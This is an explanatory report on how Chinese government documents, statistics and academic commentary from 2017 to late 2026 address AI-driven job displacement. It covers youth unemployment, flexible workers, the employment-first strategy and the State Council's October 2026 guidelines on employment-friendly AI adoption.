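# How Chinese policy and academic debate treat AI job loss and the sharing of AI's gains

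## Who speaks about AI and jobs in China, and the labour market they describe

The Chinese debate on artificial intelligence (AI) and employment is about how many jobs the technology will eliminate, how many it will create, and who should receive the income it generates. Communist Party and government officials take part, along with economists, company heads, trade unionists, journalists and internet users. In August 2025 the State Council, roughly China's cabinet, launched AI Plus, an initiative to spread AI through the economy, society and government. Its targets are for AI devices, applications and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach more than 70% of society by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss*. The government also has an employment-first strategy, which commits it to weighing economic policy by its effect on jobs, and much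 of the debate is about whether it can keep both commitments.

### Which texts carry weight

A speech by Xi Jinping, a ministry's notice and an economist's article may all contain the same phrase about AI and jobs but carry very different political authority. The table roughly ranks these kinds of sources by that authority, from highest to lowest.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | What follows from it |
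|---|---|---|
| Party decisions and leaders' speeches | The Party's Central Committee; Xi Jinping and other leaders | Priorities that no lower body will openly contradict |
| Five-year plans | The State Council, with the legislature's approval for the main plan; ministries for some supplements | Targets for the period, now 2026 to 2030 |
| State Council opinions | The State Council or its General Office, sometimes jointly with the Party | Instructions to ministries and provinces to act on a subject |
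| Ministry notices and rules | One ministry or several together | Subsidies, deadlines and, in formal rules, legal duties for companies |
| Provincial plans | Provincial governments | Local versions of national policy, and often the money for it |
| Delegates' proposals | Members of the national legislature and its advisory body | Suggestions that ministries may ignore |
| Articles in Party journals and newspapers | Party schools and publishing houses | Hints of what officials are considering, or explanations of what they have decided |
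| Academic papers | Universities and research institutes | Evidence and arguments for others to take up |

The texts at the top of the table tend to be the least specific. Matt Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes Xi as setting the general direction on AI and leaving the detail to others. The main five-year plan appeared in March 2026, and in June the State Council added another for the employment-first strategy, which the risk-analysis company RANE describes as a supplement to the main plan. Near the bottom of the table, a text's position is a poor guide to its influence. For example, a Party journal may print a leader's speech, which carries the leader's authority rather than the journal's.

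An opinion (*yijian*) is guidance from a higher body to lower ones. Ministries and provincial governments should respond with their own measures, and their superiors can hold them to account if they do nothing. An opinion puts no direct legal duty on a company. A dismissed worker also could not win a case on an opinion alone, because China's Legislation Law covers statutes, administrative regulations and formal rules but not opinions.

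China's first rules on algorithms show the difference. In December 2020 the Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what users of an app see. In September 2021 nine Party and government bodies signed guiding opinions, which Sheehan classes as general guidance. The binding text, under the title "provisions", followed that December with four agencies' signatures and a list of things companies had to do. (The draft of the provisions had come out in August, before the opinions, so nobody should take the order too strictly.)

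The labour ministry said in January 2026 that it was drafting a document on AI and jobs (Li, 2026, *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift*). On 23 October, the State Council General Office published its own text, the opinions on employment-friendly development amid AI advances (the "October 2026 guidelines"). Although they are only opinions, they rank above anything a ministry could issue by itself.

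### How an idea becomes a rule

Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traced the clauses in China's AI regulations back to their sources. He calls the resulting four-layer model a policy funnel.

Sheehan's account of policymaking begins with "real-world roots", where a new technology or social problem creates a need for policy and economic conditions limit what the state can afford to do. Xi's worldview and Party ideology then determine whether this counts as a problem, and what kind. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over remedies in the "world of ideas", and Party and state bureaucracies compete with one another as they draft the rule. Sheehan stresses that the layers are porous and proposals move back and forth between them. In the AI rules he examined, most of the work happened in the world of ideas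 and the bureaucracies.

The best evidence that outsiders influence policy concerns food-delivery riders. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation into how platforms' algorithms set delivery times so short that riders broke traffic rules to meet them. According to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), the article drew on years of research by Chinese labour sociologists. It caused a public outcry, and state media joined in criticising the platforms. In the summer of 2021, Stephen G. writes, regulators told platforms to loosen their time limits and to keep riders' earnings above the minimum wage. Separately, officials were preparing rules on recommendation algorithms because the Party worried that news apps were choosing what people read. They added a clause to these rules protecting fair pay and adequate rest for workers whose schedules are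 set by algorithms.

Sociologists had already analysed the problem, a journalist made it impossible to ignore, and officials could add the remedy to a regulation already in progress. It also helped that the demand did not conflict with what the leadership wanted. Sheehan finds the debate on AI unusually open by Chinese standards, but it takes place within political limits that everyone involved knows.

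Sheehan treats how often a term appears in official newspapers as a rough proxy for the Party's interest in it, and notes that such coverage sometimes helps prepare for a policy and sometimes justifies one after the fact. In November 2025 *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, discussed legislation to manage job losses from AI, two months before the labour ministry's announcement. This timing fits the first pattern, though a single instance is weak evidence.

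Stephen G. applies the model to AI and jobs. He expects leaders to treat job loss as a matter of social stability, journalists to report on displaced workers, and companies to talk about productivity and foreign competition. He also expects the debate to stay fairly open, but the analogy looks weaker on this point. Sheehan attributed the openness to AI rules being technical and new, so that ministries and state-owned firms had no long-held positions to defend. Employment policy is old, and the labour ministry, local governments and state-owned firms all have long-held positions on it. The riders' clause also cost the treasury very little because the platforms paid for it. Local governments would have to pay part of the cost of supporting large numbers of displaced workers, and Stephen G. himself says they are already short of money.

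### The workforce and the unemployed

At the end of 2025 China had 1.405 billion people, 3.39 million fewer than a year earlier. Of these, 725 million were employed, 475 million of them in towns and cities, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The population aged 16 to 59, the usual Chinese definition of working age, was 851 million. RANE puts the fall since 2024 at 0.8%, or roughly 7 million people. People aged 60 and over made up 23% of the population. Their number grew by 13 million during the year to 323 million, according to Wang (2026), who heads the bureau's population and employment department.

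China's shrinking workforce would ordinarily make jobs easier to find, but unemployment among young people is high. Overall urban unemployment was 5.1% in October 2026 and averaged 5.2% over the first ten months, below the official target of around 5.5%, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). October's rate was 3.9% for people aged 30 to 59, 7.3% for those aged 25 to 29, and 17.2% for those aged 16 to 24, according to TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). In August the rate for the youngest group had reached 18.9%, matching the highest since the National Bureau of Statistics adopted its present method, according to Cheng's *China’s Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (2026). The bureau expects a peak every August, when new graduates are looking for work.

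People often quote China's youth unemployment figures from before and after a change in method as if they were one series. The old measure reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the bureau then stopped publishing it. In January 2024 the bureau introduced a rate that excludes students, which was 14.9% for December 2023. Kang Yi, then the bureau's director, gave the reasons at a press conference that Kankanews reported. Of the urban population aged 16 to 24, nearly 62 million were students and about 34 million were not. The old rate mixed students looking for part-time jobs with young people who had left school and needed to earn a living. The bureau also began to publish a rate for ages 25 to 29, because many Chinese now leave university so late that at 24 they are still choosing a first job.

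Excluding students is statistically defensible, but the change came just after an embarrassing record. Economists cited in Bloomberg's *China Says Youth Jobless Rate Excluding Students Was 14.9%* (2024) said the December figure was hard to judge without earlier figures calculated the same way. The drop from 21.3% to 14.9% is therefore not a measure of how much youth unemployment fell. If all 34 million young non-students were working or looking for work, October's 17.2% rate would mean a little under 6 million were unemployed. The true number is probably lower because some are doing neither.

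More graduates enter the labour market each year. *2027届全国普通高校毕业生规模预计1299万人* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports that universities and colleges expect 12.99 million graduates in 2027, up from about 12.2 million in 2025. The government's target for new urban jobs in 2026 is "more than 12 million". Comparing these figures overstates the shortage of jobs, because the official count of new jobs subtracts people who leave the workforce, and graduates can take the jobs of those who retire. Still, graduates alone could fill the whole target, and rural migrants and laid-off workers also need jobs.

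### Flexible workers and household registration

The unemployment rate also misses a good deal of insecurity among people who have work. Flexible workers are people without a standard employment contract, such as couriers, ride-hailing drivers and the self-employed. *New forms of employment set to receive solid govt support* (Cheng, 2026) repeated the labour ministry's figure of over 200 million in March 2026, but Li Zhide points out in an essay that this figure dates from around 2021. The China Research Center for New Forms of Employment estimated 280 million for 2025, partly from a survey with 28,450 valid responses, and projected 320 million for 2026, which NTU's *Number of people in China engaged in flexible employment* (2026) puts at over 44% of all employment. The apparent growth of 80 million in four years is uncertain because the figures may use different definitions. Even the lowest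 figure is more than a quarter of everyone in work.

Li warns against reading flexible work as hidden unemployment, because the category includes programmers who choose their clients as well as riders who work ten hours a day for whatever orders arrive. Hong Kong Labour Rights Monitor's *China's push for 'flexible work' masks surging unemployment* takes the opposite view. It cites a March 2026 directive in which two ministries encouraged graduates to take up self-employment and flexible work, and a glut of drivers in Shenzhen, where the average ride-hailing car made 13 trips a day in April. The Monitor is a campaigning group, and a glut of drivers in one city cannot establish how many flexible workers would rather have a regular job. But its argument does rest on a real feature of the statistics. The bureau counts anyone who earns money by supplying goods or services as employed, so an office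 worker who loses a job to AI and starts delivering meals the next week is never counted as unemployed.

Such a worker may also lack unemployment insurance, which covered 249 million people at the end of 2025, about a third of those in work.

Household registration, or *hukou*, adds a further division. Every Chinese citizen has a registered home, and the right to many public services has traditionally depended on living there. People's Daily (2026) reports that more than 250 million people live in towns where they have no local registration, including 170 million rural migrant workers and family members. The newspaper describes Liu Yulin, who comes from Yichun and works in Nanchang, the provincial capital. During her first pregnancy, in 2021, she had to return to Yichun to get the maternity services and fee reductions that Nanchang residents had. During her second, in 2025, she could get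 them in Nanchang.

The state has been loosening the household registration system for years. China Daily's *China advances urban-rural integration* (2025) reported that cities with fewer than 3 million permanent urban residents have largely lifted registration restrictions, while the biggest cities still use points to ration it. In May 2026 the State Council issued opinions on providing basic services by place of residence. But the cities with the tightest rules are also large labour markets. In Shanghai, 9.7 million of 24.9 million residents lack local registration, according to the Shanghai government's *Population* (2025).

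In October 2026, measured unemployment was 4.9% among migrants, and 4.8% among those with rural registration, against 5.2% among locals (Guo 2026, *国家统计局：10月份国民经济运行总体平稳、向新向优 就业形势总体稳定*). One plausible reason is that migrants who lose their jobs cannot afford to wait in the city, so they take whatever work there is or go back to their villages, where an urban survey does not count them.

### Displacement, job creation and the labour share

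Displacement is the loss of a job, or part of one, because a machine now does the work. When software takes over invoicing, a bookkeeper loses part of a job, and if the firm then needs three bookkeepers instead of five, two people lose their whole jobs. Job creation includes new occupations, such as supervising AI systems, and extra posts in old occupations when AI makes a product cheaper and customers buy more of it. The net effect on employment is job creation minus displacement. Even when the net effect is small, many people may have lost jobs, and they are often not the people who get the new ones.

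The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers:

labour share = (average wage × number of workers) ÷ output

In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers each earn 60,000 yuan a year and together produce 10 million yuan of output. Wages total 6 million yuan, so the labour share is 60%. AI then displaces 20 workers and creates 10 new jobs, while output rises to 12 million yuan and the average wage to 64,000. The 90 people in work earn 5.76 million yuan in total, so the labour share falls to 48%. Workers as a group receive less money than before, although both output and the average wage have risen. To keep the share at 60%, the average wage would have had to rise to 80,000 yuan.

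Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the number of workers shows that the labour share equals the average wage divided by output per worker, so it falls whenever output per worker grows faster than wages. The share is hard to measure, particularly in China, because a shopkeeper's or driver's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the shop or the car, and statisticians have to decide how to split it. The bureau's communiqué for 2025 gives no figure for the labour share, but it reports that output per worker rose 6.1% after inflation while the monthly income of migrant workers rose 2.3%, in a year when consumer prices were flat. Because migrant workers make up about two-fifths of the people in work, this gap suggests the labour share may have fallen, but it does not establish that it did.

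## Employment first: official documents from 2017 to mid-2026

Under the employment-first strategy, ministries should assess how a major policy or industrial project will affect employment before they approve it, and set fiscal, monetary, industrial and trade policy to support jobs. The name dates from the five-year plan for 2011 to 2015, according to The Paper's *促进高质量充分就业* (2026).

In its June 2026 plan for carrying out the strategy, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划*, the State Council says that workers find their own jobs, the market regulates employment, and the government promotes it and encourages people to start businesses. The strategy does not promise everyone a job. The closest thing to a guarantee is that officials must make sure at least one member of any household in which nobody works finds a job.

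Since 2017 officials have gone from expecting AI to create jobs to planning for the jobs it may eliminate. The change was uneven, and they never stopped using hopeful language.

### How displacement entered the documents

In July 2017 the State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan listed changes in the structure of employment among the problems AI might cause. Most of its instructions on labour concerned training people for the skilled jobs the State Council expected AI to create. In one sentence, the State Council also told officials to help people doing simple, repetitive work and people who had lost their jobs because of AI move to other posts.

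Fourteen months later, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), issued guidance on the digital economy and jobs with 18 other bodies, including the national trade union federation (*关于发展数字经济稳定并扩大就业的指导意见*, 2018). Unlike the earlier document, the guidance did not mention workers whom AI might replace. The agencies named AI among the industries that should grow and create more and better work, and they wanted the digital economy to be an important source of employment by 2025. They were concerned that too few people had digital skills and that employment services had not kept up. They expected the digitisation of older industries to move workers into new and better posts. In their one clause on risk, which covers employment in general, they mostly asked for better monitoring and statistics.

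The worry returned in the employment plan for 2021 to 2025, which mentioned AI mainly as a risk, according to the financial news outlet Caixin.

In its AI Plus opinions of August 2025, the State Council presents AI as a source of jobs and also as a risk to employment. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has translated the document as *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). The opening section sets adoption targets of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Jobs come later, as the first item under people's livelihoods. That item asks officials to use AI to create new posts and improve old ones, to try out human-machine collaboration (people and AI systems completing tasks together), and to put AI first into jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. It also asks them to assess the employment risks of AI applications,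 steer innovation towards uses with high potential for creating jobs, and reduce the shock to employment.

The 2017 plan called for workers to adapt through retraining. The 2025 instruction on innovation goes further, because the State Council also wanted to influence which technology people build. The economist Cai Fang makes the academic case for this in *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025), arguing that replacing workers should not be the motive for developing AI. But elsewhere in the AI Plus opinions, the State Council calls for the wide use of AI agents in software, finance, law, transport, logistics and trade, and for experiments that combine staffed and unstaffed services. It gives no guidance on what to do when an agent that works well in one of these industries also eliminates jobs.

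In October 2025 the issue reached the highest political level, in the Party Central Committee's proposals for the next five-year plan. The proposals, as quoted in Zhou Xiaoguang's *如何认识人工智能对就业的影响*, called for better assessment of effects on employment and for a response to the impact of new technology and of changes in the external environment. "External environment" usually means trade disputes and weak foreign demand, so the Party was now treating technology as a threat to jobs on a par with those.

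### The plans of 2026

The five-year plan of March 2026, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), has a chapter on spreading digital and intelligent technology through the economy and another on employment. The Paper reports that the employment chapter makes "high-quality and full employment" a priority goal of development. According to China Daily (2026), the plan introduced the phrase "employment-friendly" development, the goal that technical upgrading should go together with job growth, and the government work report repeated it. Premier Li Qiang delivered that report, the *政府工作报告* (2026), to the legislature the same month. Reviewing 2025, he reported 12.67 million new urban jobs and listed AI among the fields in which China's research and applications lead the world.

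In May, a State Council leading group issued more specific orders in its *Action Plan for Stabilizing, Expanding and Improving the Quality of Jobs* (2026), which it had approved on 30 April. The group told state-owned firms to hire more graduates and promised guidelines on using AI to upgrade older industries, including agriculture. *China unveils action plan to stabilize employment, expand hiring* (Li, 2026) reports that it also wanted more demand for new occupations such as data labelling and AI training. The group wanted companies that adopt AI to retrain affected workers rather than let them go. Li and Xinhua both describe this as a request, not a duty. Li writes that the government is "encouraging" companies to do it, and Xinhua that it is "urging" them.

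The employment plan that the State Council signed on 11 June and published on 17 June is the most detailed of these documents. Its minimum requirement, or "bottom line", is that there must be no risk of large-scale unemployment. The State Council does not define "large-scale", and the closest it comes to a number is the ceiling on the unemployment rate. The table gives the plan's main targets, as listed in China Policy's *15th 5-year plan for employment priority strategy*.

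| Measure | 2025 | Target for 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed urban unemployment, annual average | 5.2% | Below 5.5% |
| Urban share of all employment | 65.6% | 68% by 2030 |
| Skilled workers as a share of the employed | 30% | 35% by 2030 |
| Average schooling of the working-age population | 11.3 years | 11.7 years |
| People with unemployment insurance | 249 million | 255 million |
| People with work-injury insurance | 305 million | 345 million |
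| Growth in output per worker | 6.1% | Faster than GDP |
| New urban jobs | 12.67 million | No five-year figure |

The last row gives no target figure, which is new. The State Council's *“十四五”就业促进规划* (2021) reports that China added 65.64 million urban jobs from 2016 to 2020. The target for 2021 to 2025 was over 55 million, which China reached by August 2025. For 2026 to 2030, the State Council promises only a substantial number of new urban jobs, with targets set each year.

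The dropped figure was a poor measure of displacement because the official count makes no deduction for people who lose their jobs. If a company replaces a bookkeeper with software and the bookkeeper then finds work in a shop, the count goes up by one. By this count, China added 10.52 million urban jobs in the first nine months of 2026, 87.7% of the year's target, according to CCTV News's *我国将开展适应人工智能发展促就业行动* (2026). The total was ahead of schedule in a year when youth unemployment matched its record.

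The labour ministry's own five-year plan, released in July, sets a different target: to help 25 million unemployed urban workers into new jobs by 2030 (Xinhua, *China targets stable employment, enhanced social security in next five years*, 2026). Caixin's *China Pivots Labor Strategy to Focus on Re-Employing 25 Million Urban Jobless* (2026) calls this a "stark departure" from counting gross job creation. This target is at least closer to what a displaced worker needs. The ministry also announced three programmes: one to create AI jobs in new industries, one to find digital work in old industries, and one to help workers change posts (Wu, *拓宽新兴领域人工智能就业新空间*, 2026).

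### The order to track AI's effect on jobs

The State Council deals with AI in two parts of its June plan. Clause 4 covers the use of AI to promote employment and entrepreneurship and does not mention job losses. The State Council addresses those near the end, in clauses 31 and 32, where it tells officials to study AI's effect on employment, watch for trouble in particular regions, industries and groups, and improve the system for warning of and handling AI-related job risks. Local governments that can afford it may set up reserve funds. China Policy concludes that the State Council has raised AI "from a risk-response topic to a core macroeconomic task". Compared with the 2021 plan, the June plan has a more hopeful tone on AI and more extensive measures against job losses.

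The plan also provides for a dedicated survey system to track how widely employers use AI, how many jobs it creates and eliminates, and how demand for skills changes. Caixin and China Policy both report that the authorities will establish the system, but The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs a national priority* notes that the plan's wording is "researches the establishment of", and that nothing in the plan exists yet. In Chinese official usage, that wording normally marks an early stage, so The Next Web's reading is probably safer.

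Bloomberg reported, according to The Next Web, that officials intend to track the labour market using industrial electricity use, social-insurance records and mobile payments. The plan mentions only a better monitoring network and more data sharing between departments. Industrial electricity use falls when a factory closes, but it would not show that an insurer had replaced half its claims staff with AI. Social-insurance records would show the insurer's cuts, but they would miss many flexible workers.

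In July the labour ministry, the NDRC, the industry ministry and the National Data Administration followed with "implementing opinions" on using AI in the labour ministry's own field. According to a ministry official's summary in National Business Daily's *人社部：加快建立人工智能就业影响评估体系* (2026), the four bodies want to speed up work on a system for assessing AI's effect on employment and steer innovation towards uses with high potential for creating jobs, a phrase they took word for word from the AI Plus opinions. Eleven months after those opinions, the assessment system still had to be built. The October 2026 guidelines again call for a mechanism to assess the employment risks of adopting AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026).

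### State firms as employers in a downturn

The government has more direct control over hiring at state-owned companies than at private ones, and uses it when private employers cut back. A yearly state-led recruitment drive began in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. By June 2026 it had advertised over 13 million posts and collected more than 88 million CVs, according to Wang Shichuan's commentary *将青春奋斗融入国家发展大局* (2026) in the Party newspaper *Guangming Daily*. That is nearly seven CVs per post, but the figures do not show how many posts were filled. Wang calls state firms the "ballast" of employment and private firms its "reservoir", and warns organisers against simply relisting existing vacancies.

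In Fujian, for example, four provincial departments told state firms in the *关于做好2025年高校毕业生等青年就业创业工作的通知* (2025) that, in principle, they should recruit over 10% more graduates than the year before. State firms must normally keep total pay within a limit approved by their government owner, so the departments also extended a policy that raises the limit for firms taking on extra staff. They made graduate employment part of the assessment of local officials and held the most senior official in each place answerable for it.

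The national order of May 2026 is harder to interpret. China Daily reports that state firms must increase campus recruitment by more than five percentage points over the previous year's level, while Li writes that they must raise the proportion of campus recruitment by that amount. On Li's version, a firm that hires 1,000 people a year could raise the campus share from 40% to 45% by hiring 50 more graduates and 50 fewer other applicants, leaving total employment the same. The June plan calls for state firms to keep the scale of their recruitment stable, which would fit Li's version.

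Even on the more generous reading, a 5% rise in state firms' graduate hiring would have a modest effect. The 2026 graduating class is 12.7 million, 480,000 more than the year before. The rise would absorb that increase only if state firms already hired 9.6 million graduates a year, three-quarters of the 2026 class.

Ouyang Jun, an economist at Southwestern University of Finance and Economics, told Caixin that giving state firms the leading role is new, since earlier plans relied more on private and smaller companies. The idea makes sense in a recession, when a state firm can hire early, accept lower profits for a year or two, and have the staff it needs when demand recovers. But jobs lost to AI may not come back. If they do not, the firm has to keep paying people it does not need or let them go later, and its own use of AI will leave it with more of them.

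### Can China meet both the adoption targets and the jobs floor?

As written, the adoption targets could be met at almost any level of employment. They measure the spread of "new-generation smart terminals, agents and other applications". The State Council counts AI phones and computers, connected cars, smart home devices and wearables as such terminals, but does not say what the 70% and 90% are percentages of. If nearly everyone owned a phone with an AI assistant, China might get most of the way to 90% without any company replacing a worker. Reports that China plans to automate 90% of its economy by 2030 are based on a misreading of the target.

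The 5.5% ceiling on urban unemployment leaves little room for job losses. With 475 million urban workers and a rate of 5.2%, about 26 million people in towns and cities are looking for work. At 5.5%, the number would be about 27.5 million. A net loss from AI of about 1.5 million jobs, or 0.3% of urban jobs, could therefore push unemployment to the ceiling if the displaced workers kept looking for work.

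The constraint is looser because displaced workers who turn to flexible work still count as employed and because the workforce is shrinking. The State Council has set a target for output per worker to grow faster than GDP. That is possible only if the number of workers falls, which means that it expects total employment to decline. In 2025 GDP grew 5% and output per worker 6.1%, so the number of workers fell by about 1%. If that went on for five years, total employment would drop from 725 million to about 690 million. If 68% of those jobs were urban, there would be roughly 469 million urban jobs, 6 million fewer than now, and the government would have met both targets. The June plan promises steady growth in urban employment, but none of its numerical targets requires it.

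A smaller workforce can hide displacement only if the people leaving roughly match the jobs that disappear, and there is no particular reason to expect that. Those retiring are in their fifties and sixties, and many worked in factories, on building sites or on farms. AI agents are arriving in software, finance and law, where graduates look for work. The overall unemployment rate can stay under its ceiling while one group does very badly, as was already happening in October 2026, when the youth rate was more than three times the overall rate.

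So the government can probably meet its adoption targets and keep the official unemployment rate below 5.5%, at least if AI displaces people gradually. It is much less clear that it could do both if companies replaced several million office workers in a single year. The measures in the June plan are not on that scale. The target for unemployment insurance, for instance, is to cover only 6 million more people in five years.

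### Which commitment comes first

Officials deny that they must choose between employment and other goals. In its June plan, the State Council wants high-quality development to also expand and improve employment. The Paper, explaining the five-year plan, writes that other policies do not have to "give way" to employment, because all of them should push in the same direction. In Liu (2026), *国务院印发规划*, an NDRC official concedes that pressure on employment is constant and that structural problems continue to appear. But the State Council considers the main problem to be a mismatch between the workers available and the workers employers want. On that view, AI and employment support each other, because training fixes the mismatch and AI creates new jobs.

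Nie Riming, deputy director of the Shanghai Institute of Finance and Law, is less sure about the remedy. Nie calls the June measures comprehensive but adds that "employment is ultimately a growth issue" (Huang, 2026, *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan*). If companies are not hiring because demand is weak, retraining mostly changes who gets the existing jobs. About 70% of unemployed young people are university graduates, Huang reports, so a simple lack of education cannot explain their unemployment. They may still have studied the wrong subjects, as the State Council believes.

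The Next Web argues that adoption comes first, and describes the employment plan as a political hedge behind the AI build-out. Some evidence in the documents supports this. They give numbers and dates for adoption, but the five-year figure for new jobs has been dropped and the tracking system is at the research stage. Responses to AI Plus also focused mostly on speed. Zhou Min, deputy director of the State Information Center, a government research body, told Jia (2025) of *China Youth Daily* that the opinions would speed up the merging of AI with the real economy.

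But the unemployment ceiling is also a numerical target, and exceeding it would embarrass leaders far more than reaching 65% AI adoption instead of 70%. The documents best fit a government that pushes adoption in ordinary times and would slow it if unemployment rose sharply. This is an inference, since no official has said so.

In the June plan, the State Council tells officials to be cautious about policies that clearly reduce employment, and to assess how major policies, major projects and the location of major industries would affect jobs. Ouyang called this a "very significant signal" but warned that it could conflict with other policy goals, according to Caixin. The real test will be a project that raises output but eliminates jobs. The number of jobs a project provides is only "an important reference" for the officials who approve it, and they decide how much weight to give it. The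 rule does not cover a private company's decision to buy software.

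## Employment-friendly AI: what the October 2026 guidelines ask for

In guidelines signed on 16 October 2026 and published a week later, the State Council General Office told ministries and provinces to slow the replacement of workers by AI. Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, describe a shift from responding to layoffs to limiting them beforehand. Chen Jianlu, a professor of vocational education, had explained employment-friendly development similarly in *以就业友好型发展夯实高质量就业根基* (2026). In his account, officials should think about jobs when they draft industrial policy or plan university courses, before anyone is out of work.

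Supporters say this does not mean slower technology. In *“短暂的安静期”，政策应对最好的窗口期* (2026), the *China Youth Daily* reporter Zhang Junbin writes that the point is for workers to prepare sooner. But companies can adopt AI quickly without displacing many people only if they use it where they are short of staff, or find other work for the people whose tasks it takes over. The guidelines contain measures for both, but most are voluntary for companies.

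### The 18 tasks, sorted by force

Xinhua's Chinese summary names all 18 tasks but omits the sentences beneath them, which show how binding each measure is. For example, the full text firmly requires job-risk assessments for only one class of AI projects, while the summary's phrase "establish a mechanism" suggests that they cover every project. The table sorts the main measures in the six areas.

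| Area and tasks | Instructions to officials | Encouragement | Study and trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating jobs (1–4) | Carry out AI Plus; support small AI start-ups; define new occupations | Eastern provinces to build core AI industries; developers to make cheap tools for small firms | Low-cost ways for small firms to adopt AI |
| Employment-friendly upgrading (5–7) | Promote human-machine collaboration; follow an order of adoption; assess some projects for job risks | Companies to try out an unemployment buffer period | None |
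| Skills (8–9) | Teach AI at every stage of education; run AI training programmes | Universities to revise courses; graduates, migrants and unemployed people to train | None |
| Employment services (10–12) | Upgrade job-matching platforms; help eligible displaced workers; pay unemployment benefit on time and in full | Recruitment firms to develop AI job-search and interview tools | Software that works out who qualifies for which policy |
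| Workers' rights, social security and income distribution (13–15) | Press companies to obey labour law; act against unlawful uses of algorithms; extend a work-injury insurance pilot | Flexible workers to join the employees' pension scheme | The protection workers need when they share tasks with AI |
| Monitoring and response (16–18) | Share data; survey AI's effects; write contingency plans | None | Effects on jobs and incomes, partly through new research centres |

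Labour and planning departments at each level coordinate the work. The guidelines are only opinions, so they create no new legal duties for companies. Under the guidelines, officials should press companies to pay wages, allow rest and keep workplaces safe, which labour law already requires.

About a third of the tasks deal directly with displacement. Most of the others concern new businesses, training and job-matching, and would have fit in the more hopeful documents of 2017 and 2018.

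### Assessing a project's risk to jobs

The rule that major policies and projects be assessed for job risks is older than the guidelines. It is in the June plan and had already appeared in a 2024 central document, according to Beijing News's *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026). The State Council has now applied the idea to AI.

The firm requirement covers AI application projects that involve "market access" (the usual Chinese term for official permission to enter a line of business) and could seriously harm employment. When officials review such a project, they must also assess the risk to jobs, and the departments concerned must organise help for people who will need other work. Officials assess all other AI projects "in light of actual conditions", which lets them skip the assessment.

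Beijing News points out that the State Council has not listed industries or set a threshold for what counts as a hard hit. The newspaper also warns against reading the clause as a new approval stage for every AI project. If a company needs no permission to buy software, officials have no review at which they could ask about jobs.

Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang province, is an example of how the broader assessments work. The company or agency behind a project first assesses how the project will affect jobs. The labour department then makes its own assessment, bringing in experts and other departments if necessary. Tiantai had assessed 13 major projects in this way by the end of November 2025. The method depends heavily on honest disclosure, because only the company knows how many of its current staff it plans to keep.

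The only consequence the State Council names for a bad assessment is help for the workers. It does not tell officials what to do with the project itself, so the assessment looks more like planning than a veto. If officials skip an assessment, their superiors can reprimand them, but the guidelines set no penalty or deadline and give workers no way to demand an assessment.

Another weakness is that the guidelines require an assessment only at the initial review. AI is improving quickly, so an estimate that is accurate at approval could be badly out of date a year later. Shen Wei, a linguist at Central China Normal University, argues in *减缓AI替代冲击 释放就业发展新动能* (China Youth Daily, 2026) that companies should examine the affected jobs, the workers' skills and the difficulty of finding them other work before adopting AI, then adjust training during the change and follow the workers afterwards.

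### The order of adoption

In task 6 the State Council repeats the AI Plus instruction to introduce AI first in dangerous or hard-to-fill jobs. It also tells officials to be careful about how widely, intensively and fast companies introduce AI in labour-intensive industries. A Renmin University professor defends this sequence in China Education Daily's *有效减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), arguing that AI belongs in the dirty, dangerous and dull jobs that people do not want. Shen adds that the sequence does not limit innovation and that it prevents too many job losses from coming at once.

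The argument about pace is sound within limits. If 5% of a factory's workers retire or resign each year, the factory can automate 5% of its jobs a year without dismissing anyone. But according to Xinhua, more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had already adopted AI by the end of 2025.

The order matters most to officials who choose pilot projects, hand out subsidies or supervise state-owned firms. They need to distinguish industries that are short of workers from those that employ many, but some industries are both. Lou Lingtong, who manages a robotics company in Zhejiang, points out in Beijing News that clothing manufacturers constantly need to replace people who retire or leave. Clothing is also a typical labour-intensive industry, so an official could cite task 6 either to introduce robots there quickly or to hold them back. The guidelines set no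 penalty for private companies that ignore the order.

The order also suits factories better than offices. Office work is seldom dangerous, and so many graduates want it that employers rarely lack applicants. Zhu Yanran (2026), in *国办发文定调！缓解AI就业替代，解法有哪些*, reports a different test proposed by Wei Qijia, a researcher at the State Information Center. Wei wants officials to classify uses of AI and regulate "non-essential" replacement of workers that adds nothing to social welfare, while allowing for companies' different stages of development. That test could cover office work, but someone would have to decide whether cheaper customer service counts as a gain in welfare.

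### Human-machine collaboration and token staffing

In the guidelines, the State Council also tells officials to promote human-machine collaboration in industry and farming, but it does not define the term. As Shen describes it, AI sorts information, produces a first analysis and carries out routine steps, while people spend the time saved on quality control, difficult decisions and service to individual customers. Shen leaves the final judgement to people because a model can produce a fluent analysis that does not fit the situation or the rules of the profession.

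Automation that merely leaves a few people in place can look much like collaboration between workers and AI on an organisation chart. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the workers have the authority, time and knowledge to change the result. Someone who approves 2,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, so their main role is probably to take the blame for mistakes.

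Collaboration can also turn into full automation. Beijing News describes a translator in Guangdong who worked on subtitles for short dramas sold abroad. At first AI translated and she corrected its work. Later, to save money, her employer gave the checking to AI too and eliminated her job.

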